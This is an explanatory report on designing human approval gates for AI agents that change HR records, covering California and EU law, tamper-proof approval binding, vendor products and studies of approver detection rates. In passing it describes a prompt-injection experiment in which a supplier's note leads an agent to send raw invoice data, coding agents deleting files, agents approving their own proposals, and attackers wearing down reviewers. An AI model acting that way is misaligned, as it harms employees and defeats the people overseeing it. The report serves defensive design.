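CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) define human involvement and cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business's technology falls outside that category only if a human reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A reviewer who understands the output but cannot reject it does not meet these conditions, nor does a senior manager who approves it without looking.

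The duties for businesses that use such technology for significant decisions begin on 1 January 2027, according to CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). Significant decisions include those on hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal. The business has to give notice beforehand, explain the technology's role on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. Proper human review takes a tool outside the definition, so a business can avoid these duties by adding an approval gate with such review, but the rules don't require one. The employment law firm Littler advises employers to weigh the burden of that review against the cost of compliance. It considers review feasible when a manager evaluates individual employees, but perhaps impractical when software ranks thousands of applicants.

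The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 is stricter about firing and discipline. From 1 July 2027, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on the system's output must have a person corroborate the decision, using the underlying data or other evidence. The employer may not use output for the decision if the output can't be corroborated, or if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also give the employee a separate written notice and, if the employee asks, describe the data the system used. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) notes that the law doesn't define "primarily relies", and predicts litigation over the term.

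A second article, National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026), gives the example of an AI that reads timecards and reports an employee for chronic absenteeism. The reviewer checks the file and finds that the employee was on protected leave, so the statute bars the employer from using the output to punish them. But it doesn't require the employer to delete "chronic absenteeism" from the record, where a promotion panel might still find it.

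Corroboration is also less reliable when agents write to personnel records. The statute lists personnel files and managers' evaluations among the evidence a reviewer may use. Suppose one agent recommends dismissing an employee for poor performance, and the reviewer finds support in three critical notes on file. If another agent inferred those notes from the same messages the first agent used, the reviewer is counting the same evidence twice. The statute does not exclude AI-written entries, so a careful employer would need to show reviewers where each entry came from.

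The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, and each violation carries a $500 civil penalty. In an enforcement case, once it is clear that an employer used an automated system for a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

### Which writes need a gate

None of these laws requires an employer to have a person approve every write, so Nolan Vale's no-exceptions rule goes well beyond them. An employer may let an agent record a new address, copy a start date from a contract or update a leave balance without human approval, as long as the employer keeps the data accurate and deals with corrections.

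In the EU, the case for compulsory human approval is strongest when an inferred value changes pay, benefits or employment status without any further human decision. Unless an exception applies, Article 22 requires real human involvement before the change takes effect. For Dana's hours, that means before payroll uses them, and in practice it is simplest to require approval before the AI writes them to the record. The employer has more choice with a performance rating, because it could leave the rating unapproved and have the promotion panel judge the evidence afresh. It would then have to show that the panel really did so.

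From July 2027, an employer in California that lets an AI agent decide on a written warning and file it alone would almost certainly break the new law, assuming a warning counts as a disciplinary decision. The statute doesn't define that term. Most private employers elsewhere in the US have no comparable duty, though discrimination and wage laws still apply to whatever the agent does.

Some entries are unlawful even if a person approves them. California's new law prohibits using an automated system to infer a worker's protected status, such as religion or disability. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) describes another California law that, from January 2027, bans AI surveillance tools that infer employees' emotions, except for safety reasons. The EU AI Act already bans inferring emotions at work from faces, voices or other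 biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Employers should block such entries before they reach an approver.

Where the law requires a human approver, the EU and Californian tests for what that person needs are largely the same. An approver who sees only "Weekly hours: 40 to 32, from 1 March" and a button can't tell that the agent assumed an eight-hour day, so the approval would probably fail both tests. For the approval to pass, the approver would need to see the manager's email, the assumption and the effect on pay, and know enough about working patterns to notice what is missing from the email. They would also need time to ask the manager and the authority to change or refuse the entry. The employer should keep evidence of all this, because it may have to prove that the review was real.

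## Building the approval step

With an approval gate, the agent would only have proposed cutting Dana's weekly hours from 40 to 32, and payroll would have kept using 40 until somebody accepted the change. The gate helps only if the proposal reaches someone who can tell it is wrong and the software then writes exactly what that person accepted.

### Dana's change from email to record

In February the agent reads the manager's email and looks up Dana's current hours. Its account in the HR system lets it read certain fields and file proposals, but not change anything. Vale enforces this in the agent's own code, but the HR system should also refuse any write from the agent's account. Otherwise, another tool using the same account could bypass that code and change the record.

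Vale also lists which fields an agent may read for each kind of task. His review-drafting agent gets the worker's role, goals and feedback, but not their pay history. For Dana's change, the agent needs her current hours and contract, but not her performance ratings.

The agent must also identify the right employee. Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, describe tools for a work-order system that accept a description, search for matches and ask for clarification if several fit. In their test of 50 tasks, errors from made-up or wrong identifiers fell from 14 to 2, and completed tasks rose from 32 to 44. They were testing their own design, and the new tools differed from the old ones in several other ways, so the lookup may explain only part of the improvement. Still, when employees share a name, asking which one is meant before filing a proposal takes little effort.

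The agent now files a pending change. In Vale's design, this record includes the worker, the field, the proposed value, a justification, the approver and an expiry time 48 hours later. It should also include the old value, the effective date and the passage the agent relied on. Dana's record would show her weekly hours changing from 40 to 32 on 1 March and quote her manager's words, "moves to a four-day week from March". The justification would be that four eight-hour days make 32 hours.

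The system picks an approver and sends them the proposal. If the approver rejects it, Dana's record stays as it was and the manager learns why. If the approver accepts it, a separate program, the write service, changes the record. Only the write service, of these programs, has permission to change Dana's hours. It receives the number of the pending change and loads everything else from storage, so the agent can't supply a different value after approval.

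The agent can do other work while it waits for approval. Pan and Hou's system gives the agent a reference number for the pending approval and notifies it of the decision later. The agent should tell the manager that the change is still awaiting approval. Otherwise, the manager may tell Dana that it has gone through.

### Tying the approval to the content

ANP2 Network, a commenter on Vale's post, found a gap in the design. Vale writes that the human approval "is the write", but nothing in his code connects the approval to the value the software finally writes. If the approver accepts a proposal for 36 hours and the agent then recalculates the value and sends 32, the log would show an approval followed by a write, and both would look normal.

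The commenter's remedy is a hash, a short code calculated from data. Changing a single character of the data produces a different code. The system calculates the hash of the proposal that the approver sees and stores it with the approval. Just before writing, the write service calculates the hash again from the data it is about to use. If the two hashes differ, it does not write.

The commenter's hash covers the worker, the field and the value, but it should also cover the effective date. Otherwise somebody could move the start of Dana's reduced hours from 1 March to 1 January, and payroll would treat her as overpaid by $2,000 while the approval still counted as valid. Including the number of the pending change in the hash stops anyone from reusing an old approval for a later proposal with the same content.

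Banks already work this way under an EU rule for electronic payments, *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*. The rule requires that the payer sees the amount and the payee, and that the authentication code is specific to both. A code for paying a plumber $200 cannot be used to pay someone else $2,000. Terraform, HashiCorp's program for setting up computer infrastructure, can similarly save a list of planned changes for review and then carry out "exactly these actions".

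Here is a short pseudocode version of the whole arrangement. "Require" means the program stops without writing if the condition is false, and "content" means everything in the pending change except its status.

```
propose(person, field, new_value, effective_date,
        source, reason, requester):
    change.id        = new unique number
    change.content   = the inputs above, plus:
        id           = change.id
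        old_value    = value in force on effective_date
        approver     = choose_approver(person, field, requester)
        expires      = now + 48 hours
    change.status    = "waiting"
    save change
    return change.id and "waiting"

approve(change_id, user, hash_from_screen):
    load change
    require user is the approver
    require status is "waiting" and now is before expires
    require hash(change.content) = hash_from_screen
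    save approval (change_id, user, hash_from_screen)
    change.status    = "approved"

write(change_id):
    as one indivisible transaction:
        load change and its approval
        if status is "written": return "already done"
        require status is "approved" and now is before expires
        require hash(change.content) = approval.hash
        require value now in force on effective_date = old_value
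        set the new value from effective_date
        change.status = "written"
```

The hash can't prove that a pending change is unaltered if somebody can replace both the change and the stored code. Approvals should therefore be stored where the agent's account can't edit them. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an Internet-Draft and not an adopted standard, proposes a stronger method in which a person verifies their identity and signs the exact action. An outside party could then check the approval without trusting the employer's logs.

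An agent working with a manager's permissions might be able to approve its own proposals if the manager can approve changes through the same interface the agent uses. The approval function should require the manager to sign in again, or at least be inaccessible to every agent.

The approver also has to see the same data that the system hashes. If the agent summarises the proposal in a chat message as "reduced to four days", the approver may accept that wording while the stored proposal contains 32 hours. The approval screen should load its values from the pending change itself.

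An edit changes the content, so it needs a new approval. When there is only one approver, the system can simply show them the corrected version and its effects before they click again. The extra click is useful because the approver may have mistyped something, such as 23 instead of 32. If a second person has already approved the old version, that approval no longer counts.

Oracle's *Keep humans in control of AI-generated content* describes another way to handle corrections. The approver writes what should change, and the workflow returns to an earlier step to produce a new version. This can repeat up to a set number of times. The AI may alter something else while making the correction, so the screen should mark every difference from the previous version.

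When Dana corrects the proposed 32 hours to 40, there is nothing left to write in the hours field. Her new pattern of four ten-hour days belongs in a different field, so recording it requires a new pending change.

### Outdated proposals, silence and retries

The record can change while a proposal is waiting. Suppose the agent proposes changing Dana's hours from 40 to 32, someone in HR changes them to 36 on Tuesday, and the approver accepts the proposal on Wednesday. The approver may not know about Tuesday's change, so the write service should check whether the hours are still 40 and refuse the write because they aren't. The hash can't detect this problem because the proposal itself hasn't changed.

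Comparing the old hours isn't always enough. If HR raises Dana's salary to $5,500 while the change is waiting, her hours are still 40, so the check passes. But her pay would now fall to $4,400, not the $4,000 the approver saw. Terraform compares version numbers instead. A saved plan contains the version number of the data it was based on, and Terraform checks that number against the latest one before applying the plan, according to a reply in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*. An HR system could keep one version number for a worker's hours, pay and contract together. One version number for the entire personnel record would be too strict, because updating Dana's phone number would block the change to her hours.

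The comparison and the write have to happen as one transaction, or another change could arrive between them. This is straightforward when the pending changes and the personnel records are in the same database. If the HR system is a separate product, the write service has to send the expected old value or version with the new value, and the HR system has to do the comparison.

If nobody answers an approval request, the record should stay unchanged. Creatio's *Set up tool confirmation* describes this behaviour in a product for building AI agents. When time runs out, the agent receives a refusal and continues without performing the action. The default limit is 5 minutes for a user in the chat and 60 minutes for a designated approver, whose limit the employer can extend to 24 hours.

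Other products leave more to the person who builds the workflow. Kore.ai's *Human Node* lets the designer choose what happens when nobody responds, with "Terminate" and "Skip" among the options. A designer who chooses "Skip" has to make sure the workflow also skips the write. In Oracle's product, the workflow resumes after a decision or a timeout, and later steps can read the result, which is "APPROVED" or "REJECTED". The workflow should write only if the result is "APPROVED". A rule that writes unless the result is "REJECTED" could change an employee's pay after a timeout, without anyone's approval.

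Expiry times should follow working hours. Under Vale's 48-hour limit, a proposal that arrives at 5pm on Friday expires at 5pm on Sunday, and an approver who works office hours never sees it. Letting proposals expire protects the record from unreviewed changes, but it can hurt the worker. If Dana had been promised a raise and the proposal expired, she would be underpaid until someone noticed. An expired change should therefore go back to the requester or on to a deputy.

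Finally, a retry must not apply the same change twice. If the network fails after the write service changes a record but before the confirmation arrives, the service will try again. Setting Dana's hours to 32 again does no harm, but a repeated request to add a $3,000 bonus would pay it twice. To prevent this, Pan and Hou give each request a key. If the same key arrives again within a set period, 24 hours by default, the tool returns the earlier result instead of repeating the action.

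Calculating the key used to detect duplicate requests from chosen parts of the request is risky for payroll. Two separate $500 bonuses for the same worker on the same day could produce the same key, and the worker would receive only one. A retry after 24 hours could pay the worker twice if the key has expired. Using the pending change's number as the key and keeping it permanently avoids both problems.

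An AI agent might read the same email twice and file two proposals with different numbers. An approver who sees them a day apart could accept both. The system should look for other recent or pending changes to the same field from the same source and show them next to the new proposal.

### Who should approve

Vale's code selects the approver by worker and field. Many employers have already divided fields in this way. By default, ServiceNow's *HR profile editable field configuration* lets employees edit personal details such as their home address and phone number, but a manager must request changes to position, department or employment dates. This division determines who may request a change, but that person may be a poor choice to approve it, so the pseudocode also passes the requester's name to the function that picks the approver.

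The worker often knows the facts best. Dana would have spotted the 32 immediately, because she had agreed to ten-hour days. A worker is also the natural approver for a new address or emergency contact. But workers have a conflict of interest when a change affects their money or standing, and might accept a bonus they haven't earned or a skill level they don't have. They may also accept a change they dislike because they don't want to argue with their manager. A thief who has logged in as the worker could approve a new bank account, so it is sensible to also send a message to the contact details already on file.

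The manager knows what they meant by the email and what they agreed with Dana, so they are well placed to notice a misreading. They also have to approve evaluations of their team members, since an evaluation should state the manager's own view. But managers have budgets, and a cut in Dana's hours frees up $1,000 a month. A manager who is preparing to dismiss someone may readily accept a harsh sentence that an agent wrote. And if the manager approving a change also requested it, nobody else has judged whether the request was proper.

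An HR specialist knows the rules and has seen many employees move to a four-day week. They are the most likely to ask how many hours Dana will work, and to know that falling below 35 hours could end her health cover. But they weren't in the conversation between Dana and her manager, so if the email had wrongly said "32 hours", they would have seen only that the proposal matched it. They usually have no personal stake in the result, though they work for the employer and may want to keep a manager happy or get through the queue.

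Two approvers can make up for each other's gaps if they answer different questions. Dana could confirm the hours in her change, and an HR specialist could check the effect on pay and benefits. Her manager has already made the request, so the specialist can go back to him if Dana's answer doesn't match it. Two managers reading the same short message would add much less, since neither would learn anything the other didn't know, and each might assume the other had checked. Both approvals should carry the same hash to show that the two people accepted the same change.

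Employers also need rules for unusual cases. A manager shouldn't approve changes to their own pay, and a deputy covering for an absent approver shouldn't be the person who made the request. If the system can't find a suitable approver, it should leave the change waiting and alert HR.

### A screen that would have exposed the error

If the approval screen shows only "Weekly hours: 40 to 32", the approver can't see what the agent assumed. A better screen would show what the manager wrote separately from what the agent added.

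| Part of the screen | What it shows for Dana |
|---|---|
| Proposed change | Weekly hours from 40 to 32, starting 1 March, no end date |
| Source | Manager's email: "moves to a four-day week from March" |
| Found in the source | Four days a week, from March |
| Not found in the source | 32 hours a week. The agent assumed eight hours a day. |
| Effect on pay | $5,000 to $4,000 a month |
| Effect on benefits | Health cover may end, because the plan requires 35 hours |
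| Question to answer | How many hours will Dana work each week, and should her pay change? |
| Choices | Accept, edit, reject, or ask the manager |

An ordinary program can search the email for the number 32 and add the line "Not found in the source" if it isn't there, so the line shouldn't depend on the agent reporting its own assumption. This check is crude, because it would miss the error if the email mentioned a room 32, and it would flag correct calculations. But it would have caught the problem in Dana's case, and it doesn't rely on the language model that made the mistake.

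The pay and benefits figures should likewise come from the payroll and benefits rules, which the system can run on the proposed value without saving it. If the agent writes the estimate itself, it may repeat its own error or leave out a consequence. The health-plan warning is especially useful because nobody would expect to find it in an email about working days.

The approval step should show the source above the agent's explanation, with enough surrounding text to make the context clear. It should link to the full message only for approvers allowed to read it, because an email about one employee's hours may also mention a colleague's illness.

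ServiceNow's *Catalog AI agent*, which fills in request forms, uses part of this design. It shows the user the values it filled in automatically and waits for approval before collecting the rest, then shows the whole request for confirmation before submitting it. A user who checks the automatic values separately is more likely to notice a guess than one who sees 15 completed fields at the end.

The question near the bottom of Dana's screen can't be answered by clicking "Accept". The approver must enter the hours before continuing, and so has to know them or find out. Doing this for every change would be tiresome, but it makes sense when an inferred number affects somebody's pay. An approver in a hurry could still copy the 32 from the top of the screen, so the field should start empty and the screen should compare the answer with the proposal only after it has been entered.

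### What the products provide

The main difference between the products is what triggers the approval. This determines how easily a change can get into the record without one.

| Product | What triggers approval | Who has to approve |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle's Human Approval node | The workflow reaches the node | A reviewer in the chat or by email |
| ServiceNow's supervised mode | The agent tries to use a tool in this mode | The user |
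| Workday's business processes | A change enters a process that requires approval | The person named by the process |
| Creatio's tool confirmation | An agent calls a tool covered by the policy | The user in the chat, or someone with a chosen role |

A Human Approval node protects only the workflow that contains it. If another workflow can change working hours without one, its changes go through without review. Creatio can apply one policy to every agent in the organisation, so a new agent that uses the same tool also needs approval. Workday's approvals are part of the HR process itself and apply to both agents and people. An approval inside the HR system is the hardest of the three to bypass, but it is only as good as the process the employer has set up.

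An approval setting may also cover fewer actions than its name suggests. In an infrastructure agent from Microsoft, "review mode" requires approval for operations on the company's cloud systems, but the agent can still send emails or post messages without approval. Although this agent isn't an HR product, an employer should check which actions the approval setting leaves out in any HR agent.

ServiceNow's *Add tools and information to an AI agent* recommends supervised mode for sensitive or critical actions, and administrators choose the mode separately for each tool. *AI Agent tools*, a guide by ServiceNow employee Chen, explains the choice as whether to ask the user for permission. That works when Dana requests an address change in the chat. It works poorly when an email triggers the agent, because there may be no user to ask, or when the user is the manager whose request needs an independent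 check. One of the tools Chen describes can update every record that meets a condition, so a condition that is too broad could affect several workers at once. The user should see a list of the affected people before approving the update.

Creatio explicitly distinguishes the two kinds of approver. With "self-confirmation", the person chatting with the agent approves the action, and the message can include the details of the change. With "delegated approval", the request goes to an approver whom the policy designates by role, such as HR specialist. To send Dana's change to her manager and other workers' changes to theirs, an employer would also need a way to match approvers to workers.

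A new Creatio policy starts in "Observe" mode, which records the agent's actions but doesn't block them. Creatio recommends using this mode to check that the policy covers the right tools before switching to "Enforce". An administrator who forgets to switch may believe that the agent's changes require approval when they are only being logged.

ServiceNow's documentation for its HR agents states that all "agentic workflow and AI agent records are read-only by default". This refers to the configuration records that define what each agent does. An agent can still change HR data, and one of them updates employees' addresses and dates of birth.

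Oracle's *Manage Employment Information with AI Assistance* describes an agent that avoids the problem for some changes. The agent can tell a manager an employee's weekly hours and contract details. If the manager wants to promote, transfer or relocate the employee, it provides a link to the right form with the employee already selected, and the manager enters the change. A similar agent for working hours could not have guessed 32, but the manager would have had to type in the hours.

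### Whose permissions the agent uses

Workday's delegate and ambient modes determine whether the agent uses a person's permissions or its own, but neither adds an approval step. In delegate mode, Dana's manager could use the agent to make only changes that both the agent's skill and the manager's own permissions allow. In ambient mode, the agent works through an account that Workday creates for it. Workday sets the mode for each skill, and customers can't change it.

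ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* makes a similar distinction. By default, an agent runs as a "dynamic user", with the identity of whoever or whatever started it. An administrator can instead give it an "AI user" with its own fixed roles. This lets an agent do things the person using it isn't allowed to do, which is occasionally necessary but dangerous for pay data. An employee who can't change salaries could start an agent that can, unless the employer restricts who may start it.

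ServiceNow also offers role masking, which limits the roles an agent can use. For example, a manager could still edit working hours while the agent acting for that manager could only read them. Role masking applies to dynamic users but not to dedicated AI users, whose roles the employer has to restrict directly.

In this design, the agent needs an identity that can only read records and propose changes, and the write service needs a separate one. An agent that uses a manager's full permissions has more access than the design allows, even if it normally files proposals. A Workday report shows which interfaces an agent's skill can use and which permissions govern them, and an employer could use it to check whether the agent has any way to write without approval.

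The employer can then test the rest with a fictitious employee. It can change the proposed value after approval, or the old value while the proposal is waiting, and see whether the write still goes through. It can let a proposal expire, and it can send the same approved bonus to the write service twice. A vendor's demonstration usually shows somebody clicking "Approve" and the record changing, which a system that fails all these tests would also do.

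## How many errors approvers catch

An approval gate stops a wrong entry only if the approver notices it. The detection rate is the share of wrong proposals that approvers reject or correct. If an agent files 20 wrong proposals in a month and approvers reject or correct 15 of them, the detection rate is 75%, and five wrong entries reach the records.

No published study appears to have measured what share of errors approvers catch when an AI agent proposes changes to personnel records. In the closest experiments, people approved an agent's actions in everyday office and personal tasks, or chose between job applicants with advice from an AI. In the two experiments on agents' actions, detection rates ranged from about 40% to 76%, depending on what people saw and how the approval worked.

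### Why approvers miss errors

Automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily, can affect even the first proposal of the day. An HR specialist who reads that Dana's four eight-hour days make 32 hours may see that the arithmetic is right and accept it, without noticing that the manager's email didn't say how long the days were. Someone who had read only the email would have had to ask.

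Approval fatigue builds up over time. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) describe it as users clicking "approve" by reflex because they get too many prompts. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity call it a core vulnerability. Google DeepMind expects attackers to exploit it by wearing reviewers down or giving them harmless-looking summaries.

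People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2005, after asking volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop looking sooner and decide more readily that nothing is there.

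A more accurate agent may make its approvers less reliable, because they see errors less often. Suppose approvers handle 1,000 proposals a month, of which 100 are wrong, and miss 20% of the errors, so 20 get through. A new model then cuts the wrong proposals to 10, but the approvers now miss half the errors, so five get through. The records are still much better than before, but an employer who relied on the old detection rate of 80% would expect only two wrong entries.

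A better agent leads to more wrong entries only if the approvers' miss rate grows by a larger factor than the agent's error rate falls. In Wolfe's experiment, the tools people were searching for became 50 times rarer, but the miss rate rose only about fourfold. A better agent's remaining errors may be harder to spot, though. For example, it might stop confusing two employees called Maria Santos but still assume that a working day has eight hours.

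Checking a number against an email differs from searching an image, so the effect may be smaller or larger for approvers. The experiments on agents don't show which, because wrong actions were common in all of them.

### Experiments on approving an agent's actions

The experiment that most closely matches an approval gate is in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). In one example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. Because the recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, the approver can spot the problem only by comparing the file's contents with the user's original request.

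The 80 participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each used one of four approval screens to decide on 12 requests, six of which they should have refused.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests stopped | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
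| The user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the action's effect stated and linked to the evidence | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People using the plainest screen approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Most of the improvement came from showing them more information. Arranging the same information around the action's effect may have helped further, but the evidence is weak because only 20 people used each screen. After adjustment, the best screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log (95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase).

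Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. When the violation depended on a link across several steps, they approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either the log or the best screen. They also refused more legitimate requests when they were given more information, 14.2% compared with 8.3%.

Dana's case is similar, because the proposal looks fine until somebody compares it with what her manager meant. HR staff might do better than these volunteers, since they know the rules and have seen similar changes before. But half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so participants had good reason to be suspicious, and a session of about 20 minutes is too short to show how months of approvals affect someone's attention. The facts on the screen were also always correct. In real use, software has to find those facts, and in a separate test it detected 89.2%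 of the violations, so some approvers would see no sign of a problem.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested what happens when people set rules in advance. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected each action. A second group had an AI model review the actions. The third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

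The group with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of this overreach than the group that reviewed each action individually. Yan's counts imply rates of about 40% and 60%. The rules themselves allowed little of the overreach, because participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, a person approved 133.

Some of these participants may have approved unrequested actions because they found them useful, so approval doesn't prove that they failed to read the prompt. In HR, an agent asked to update an address might also propose a new emergency contact. If the contact is wrong, the effect on the worker is the same whether the approver overlooked it or thought it was a helpful extra. The participants were also supervising an assistant's work for a single user, while an HR approver decides about somebody else's record.

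### Experiments on AI advice about people

Two larger experiments are closer to HR in subject, but participants chose between candidates, whereas an approver accepts or rejects a change.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, a University of Washington study of résumé screening (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 participants completed 1,526 scenarios covering 16 occupations. Each time, they had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and pick three people to interview. The résumés were of similar quality, with names and memberships that signalled the candidate's race. Each participant completed some scenarios with no AI advice or with unbiased recommendations, and others in which a simulated AI favoured white or non-white candidates.

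People picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or unbiased ones. When the recommendations favoured one group, people did too, in up to 90% of cases. Under some conditions, this happened even when they considered the recommendations poor or unimportant.

This is strong evidence that a recommendation can change what people decide, but it doesn't give a detection rate. Because the candidates were equally qualified, no single choice was wrong, and the bias appeared only across many choices. Similarly, if an agent consistently describes part-time staff as less committed in performance reviews, an approver who sees one review at a time may find each sentence reasonable.

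The European Commission's Joint Research Centre got a different result with professionals. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The HR professionals chose whom to hire from 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers, and the professionals earned more if the person they hired had got more sums right. About a third decided alone. The others saw grades from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both.

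Most participants would have earned more if they had always followed the AI's advice. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission's account of the project, also says the overseers largely ignored the AI's advice.

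Yet the generic AI, which favoured men and Germans, still shifted its users against women and Italians, although the researchers had warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants followed the fair AI no more often than the biased one. People can therefore reject much of an AI's useful advice and still pick up its bias.

The results may differ because some participants had more basis than others for deciding without the AI. The résumés in Washington were about equally good, so the recommendation could settle the choice. The professionals in Italy and Germany saw applicants who differed in education, income and interview scores, and had already stated which of these mattered to them. If so, automation bias should be strongest when approvers know little about the case. An HR specialist who has only the manager's short email would then be more prone to it than Dana,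 who agreed to ten-hour days.

### Evidence from real use

Field evidence comes mainly from programmers, who have used agents and permission prompts for longer than HR departments have. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Some agents wiped entire drives. User review contributed to 105 of the cases.

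In 80 of those 105 cases, though, nobody reviewed the action beforehand because the user had switched the prompts off, an option known as "YOLO mode". Users did this because a session could otherwise produce hundreds of prompts. In 31 cases, the prompt didn't tell the user what the command would do to the files. Some cases involved both.

The 105 cases can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because people report agents that destroy their files but not the bad commands they rejected. The collection also includes 83 reports of weaknesses that had not demonstrably harmed anyone. The reason users gave up on the prompts does apply to HR. If an employer sends every trivial change to a manager, the manager may find a way around the approval step, perhaps by asking for a blanket exemption or letting an assistant click through the queue.

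File damage is also easier to notice than a wrong personnel record. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the reports that showed when they became aware of it. A worker may go months without seeing a false sentence in a review.

### What acceptance rates show

If 98% of the AI's proposals are correct, a perfect approver would accept 98% of them. An employer can easily count how often approvers accept proposals, but a rate that high doesn't by itself show that they are rubber-stamping.

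If 20 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, a careful approver might stop 18 of them and mistakenly reject five correct ones, for an acceptance rate of 97.7%. An approver who reads nothing and rejects 23 proposals at random has the same acceptance rate but stops, on average, less than one wrong proposal.

The approval rate is informative when someone knows what share of the proposals are wrong. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, half the requests were unsafe, so a perfect approver would have accepted 50%. People with the plainest screen accepted 73%. An HR department doesn't normally know that share, because it relies on approvers to find the errors.

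Decision times also need careful interpretation. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that how closely people monitor an agent depends on perceived risk, trust in the agent, time and fatigue. An approver who spends two seconds on a new phone number may be using their attention sensibly, so a short average decision time doesn't reveal carelessness. Extreme cases can, such as a two-second decision on a pay cut when the attached email is too long to read in that time.

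A change in an approver's acceptance rate over time is a better warning sign. If the rate rises through the afternoon while the mix of proposals stays the same, fatigue is a likely cause.

### Which remedies help

Showing the source beside the proposed value has the best support. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, adding the exact action, the original instruction and the history raised detection from 45% to 67.5%. Because these were added together, the result doesn't show how much the source alone contributes. The median decision also took more than twice as long, and people found the task more demanding. Approvers can't use the source alone to detect a guess that fits it, such as Dana's 32 hours.

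Another remedy is to ask approvers for their own reading before they see the agent's. This is stricter than the empty hours field on Dana's approval screen, because the proposed 32 stays hidden until the approver enters a figure. Zana Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that, in an experiment on AI advice about food, such designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, although participants liked them less. None of the experiments on approving agents' actions tested this remedy.

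Limiting the number of proposals should reduce fatigue, but it may not make approvers pay closer attention. In Yan's experiment, rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but people still approved at least 58% of the unrequested actions that reached them. The group with rules also differed from the others in other ways, so this doesn't prove that fewer prompts failed to improve attention. Fatigue may not have been a problem in the first place, since the whole session had only 18 actions.

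How an employer limits the number of changes sent to approvers also matters. Huang and Zhou suggest blocking dangerous actions automatically, allowing low-risk ones and sending only the rest to a person. Suppose that of 1,000 changes, 700 are routine and include two errors, while the other 300 include 18. Sending only the 300 to approvers raises the error rate among the changes they review from 2% to 6%, which should also weaken the low-prevalence effect. However, no approver would see the two routine errors. Picking 300 changes at random would save as much work but leave the error rate at 2%.

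*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes several other measures, including rotating people between tasks, adding deliberate friction, flagging low-quality approvals and removing incentives to approve by default. The last would be easy to try in HR. If a manager judges approvers by how quickly they clear the queue, each rejection counts against them because it takes longer than an approval.

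### Measuring detection with seeded errors

A seeded error is a deliberately wrong proposal that the employer places in the queue to test whether approvers notice it. The software blocks it from taking effect. Airport X-ray machines similarly test screeners by adding images of weapons to pictures of real bags. Seeding measures what share of errors approvers catch, and it may also help them catch more, because they see errors more often and know that any proposal could be a test.

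The simplest way to make a seeded error is to take a correct proposal and change one detail. For example, the real email stays attached, but the proposed start date moves from 1 April to 20 March, or the bonus goes into the field for annual base pay. Real errors that someone found after approval are even better, because an approver has already missed them. If most of the seeded errors are obvious, the measured catch rate will be too high.

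The write service needs a list of the seeded proposals so it can block them, and neither the agent nor the approvers should be able to see that list. If an approver accepts a seed, the system should immediately tell them it was a seed, then send the correct proposal for a normal decision. If an approver tries to ask the manager about a seed, the system should count it as caught and stop the message, so the manager isn't asked about a request they never made.

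Suppose an employer seeds 20 errors over a month and the approvers catch 14. The measured detection rate is 70%, but 20 tests leave a lot of room for chance. A standard formula for the 95% confidence interval of a proportion gives:

```
p = 14/20 = 0.70     n = 20     z = 1.96

interval = ( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )
         = ( 0.796 ± 0.223 ) / 1.192
         = 0.48 to 0.85
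```

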